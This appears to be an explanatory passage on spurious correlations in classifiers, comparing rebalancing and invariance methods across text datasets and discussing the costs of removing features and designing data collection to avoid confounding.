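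A developer who knows which feature reveals the source can pursue invariance more directly by editing that feature. If the developer adds a copy of every scan with the other hospital's mark and the same label, the mark no longer helps predict the label. Such edits are much harder to make in text, and they don't remove clues the developer hasn't noticed.

### How the methods compare

In May 2026, Tan and colleagues compared 17 remedies with standard training on three text datasets that each combined two sources. Positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the test data reversed this ratio. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the reversal for some of the methods, averaged over five runs. The groups are probably the two sources.

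| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| MMD penalty | 85% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| GroupDRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| CDANN | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |

Downsampling did best on average, although at this imbalance it discards 60% of the training examples. LISA, the best of the more elaborate methods, blends pairs of examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that such blending may help because it implicitly balances the data.

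Downsampling added 4 percentage points for drug abuse and 10 for each of the other two tasks. Even with downsampling, accuracy in predicting death was 47% in the worse group, below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, so the small differences among the other methods mean little. The advantage of rebalancing is more convincing because it was larger on three additional datasets, where Z was a patient's sex, a mention of race or a text's genre. Scores on these averaged 38% with standard training, 56% with upsampling, 60% with LISA and 62% with downsampling.

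The comparison may underestimate the invariance methods. Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation data with the same imbalance as the training data, where relying on the source still improves accuracy, so the selection favors weak penalties. For MMD, the chosen strength was at or near the bottom of the search range on two of the three tasks. Their MMD formula also compares sources without holding the label fixed, which is the wrong condition if the label causes the text. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CDANN accounts for the label and did no better.

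The study covers only two sources and two labels at a time, one strength of imbalance in training, one direction of imbalance, and one base model, BERT. It is good evidence that a developer in this situation should try rebalancing first, but not that rebalancing would work best with dozens of hospitals.

### The costs of removal

Downsampling can leave very little data, because the rarest combination of source and label limits how many examples it keeps. If A had only one healthy patient among its 500 and B only one sick patient, downsampling would leave 4 of the 1,000 records. Reweighting would keep all the records but count each of those two patients 250 times, so the model would depend heavily on two scans. Landeiro and Culotta found that downsampling was about ten percentage points less accurate than the other methods on a collection of film reviews where only 5% of the positive reviews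 were about horror films.

More sources make the problem worse. Ten hospitals and two labels give 20 combinations, and also dividing patients by sex and five age bands gives 200, many of which may be empty. Tan and colleagues also note that many methods do not extend naturally to continuous confounders, such as pollution levels or how heavily a patient smokes. A developer can divide such a variable into bands, but differences within each band remain.

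Controlling for a variable that the input barely reveals can make a classifier worse. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether online reviews of businesses were favorable, adjusting for the type of business and the reviewer's gender. Adjusting for business type improved the F1 score by up to 20% when its link to the label changed, but adjusting for gender slightly reduced the score. The reviews contained few clues to the writer's gender, so an ordinary classifier had little false dependence on it, and the extra field only gave the model another way to overfit.

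Removal can also discard useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model that must be invariant to enthusiasm can't use the extra detail that enthusiasm produces, even if this detail helps readers everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model also performs best in the worst case if the link is purely spurious and certain other conditions hold, but not in general.

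Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature adds no information to the others. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a simple example with features a and b, where the right answer is always 2a + 2b and the spurious feature s equals a + 2b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the answer is 2. Training that prefers small weights gives the formula a + s if s is available, which is always right because it equals 2a + 2b. If s is removed, training gives 2a, which ignores b. But if s were a − 2b, a + s would equal 2a − 2b, and removing s would help. The training example is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether removing s will help.

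They also trained networks on 1,000 photos of celebrities to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. Removing a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but the effect differed greatly between groups:

| Person in the photo | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% |
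| Both | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Neither | 85.4% | 82.0% |

To recover the lost accuracy, Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photos, then trained a network without that input on both sets. Overall accuracy rose to 83.2%, and accuracy for people with earrings only was 58.7%. In their mathematical analysis, the second model makes the same predictions as the first because it learns to reconstruct the missing feature from the others. This makes the remedy risky when the removed variable is the hospital, because a model trained this way on data from the two hospitals could learn to infer the hospital from the scanner mark.

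### Preventing the problem during data collection

Tan and colleagues recommend drawing the causal diagram and dealing with confounders before collecting any data. The developer in the two-hospital example could have asked each hospital for the records of 250 sick and 250 healthy patients. This would have given 1,000 balanced records instead of the 400 left by downsampling. The proportions don't have to be exactly equal, since reweighting can correct a moderate imbalance, but every source should supply enough examples of every label.

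The developer should also record the source of each example in as much detail as possible, including the scanner and the reason for the scan. Nobody can later balance the data by scanner, or test whether a model relies on scanner identity, if the scanner wasn't recorded. Recording the severity of each case would let the developer balance the data by severity as well as disease.

Some hospitals can't supply scans with every label. If hospital A treats only people who have the disease, the developer could scan healthy volunteers on A's machines or find other hospitals that see patients with and without it. Collecting more scans of A's usual patients would not help, because neither rebalancing nor back-door adjustment can make up for having no scans of healthy people from A.
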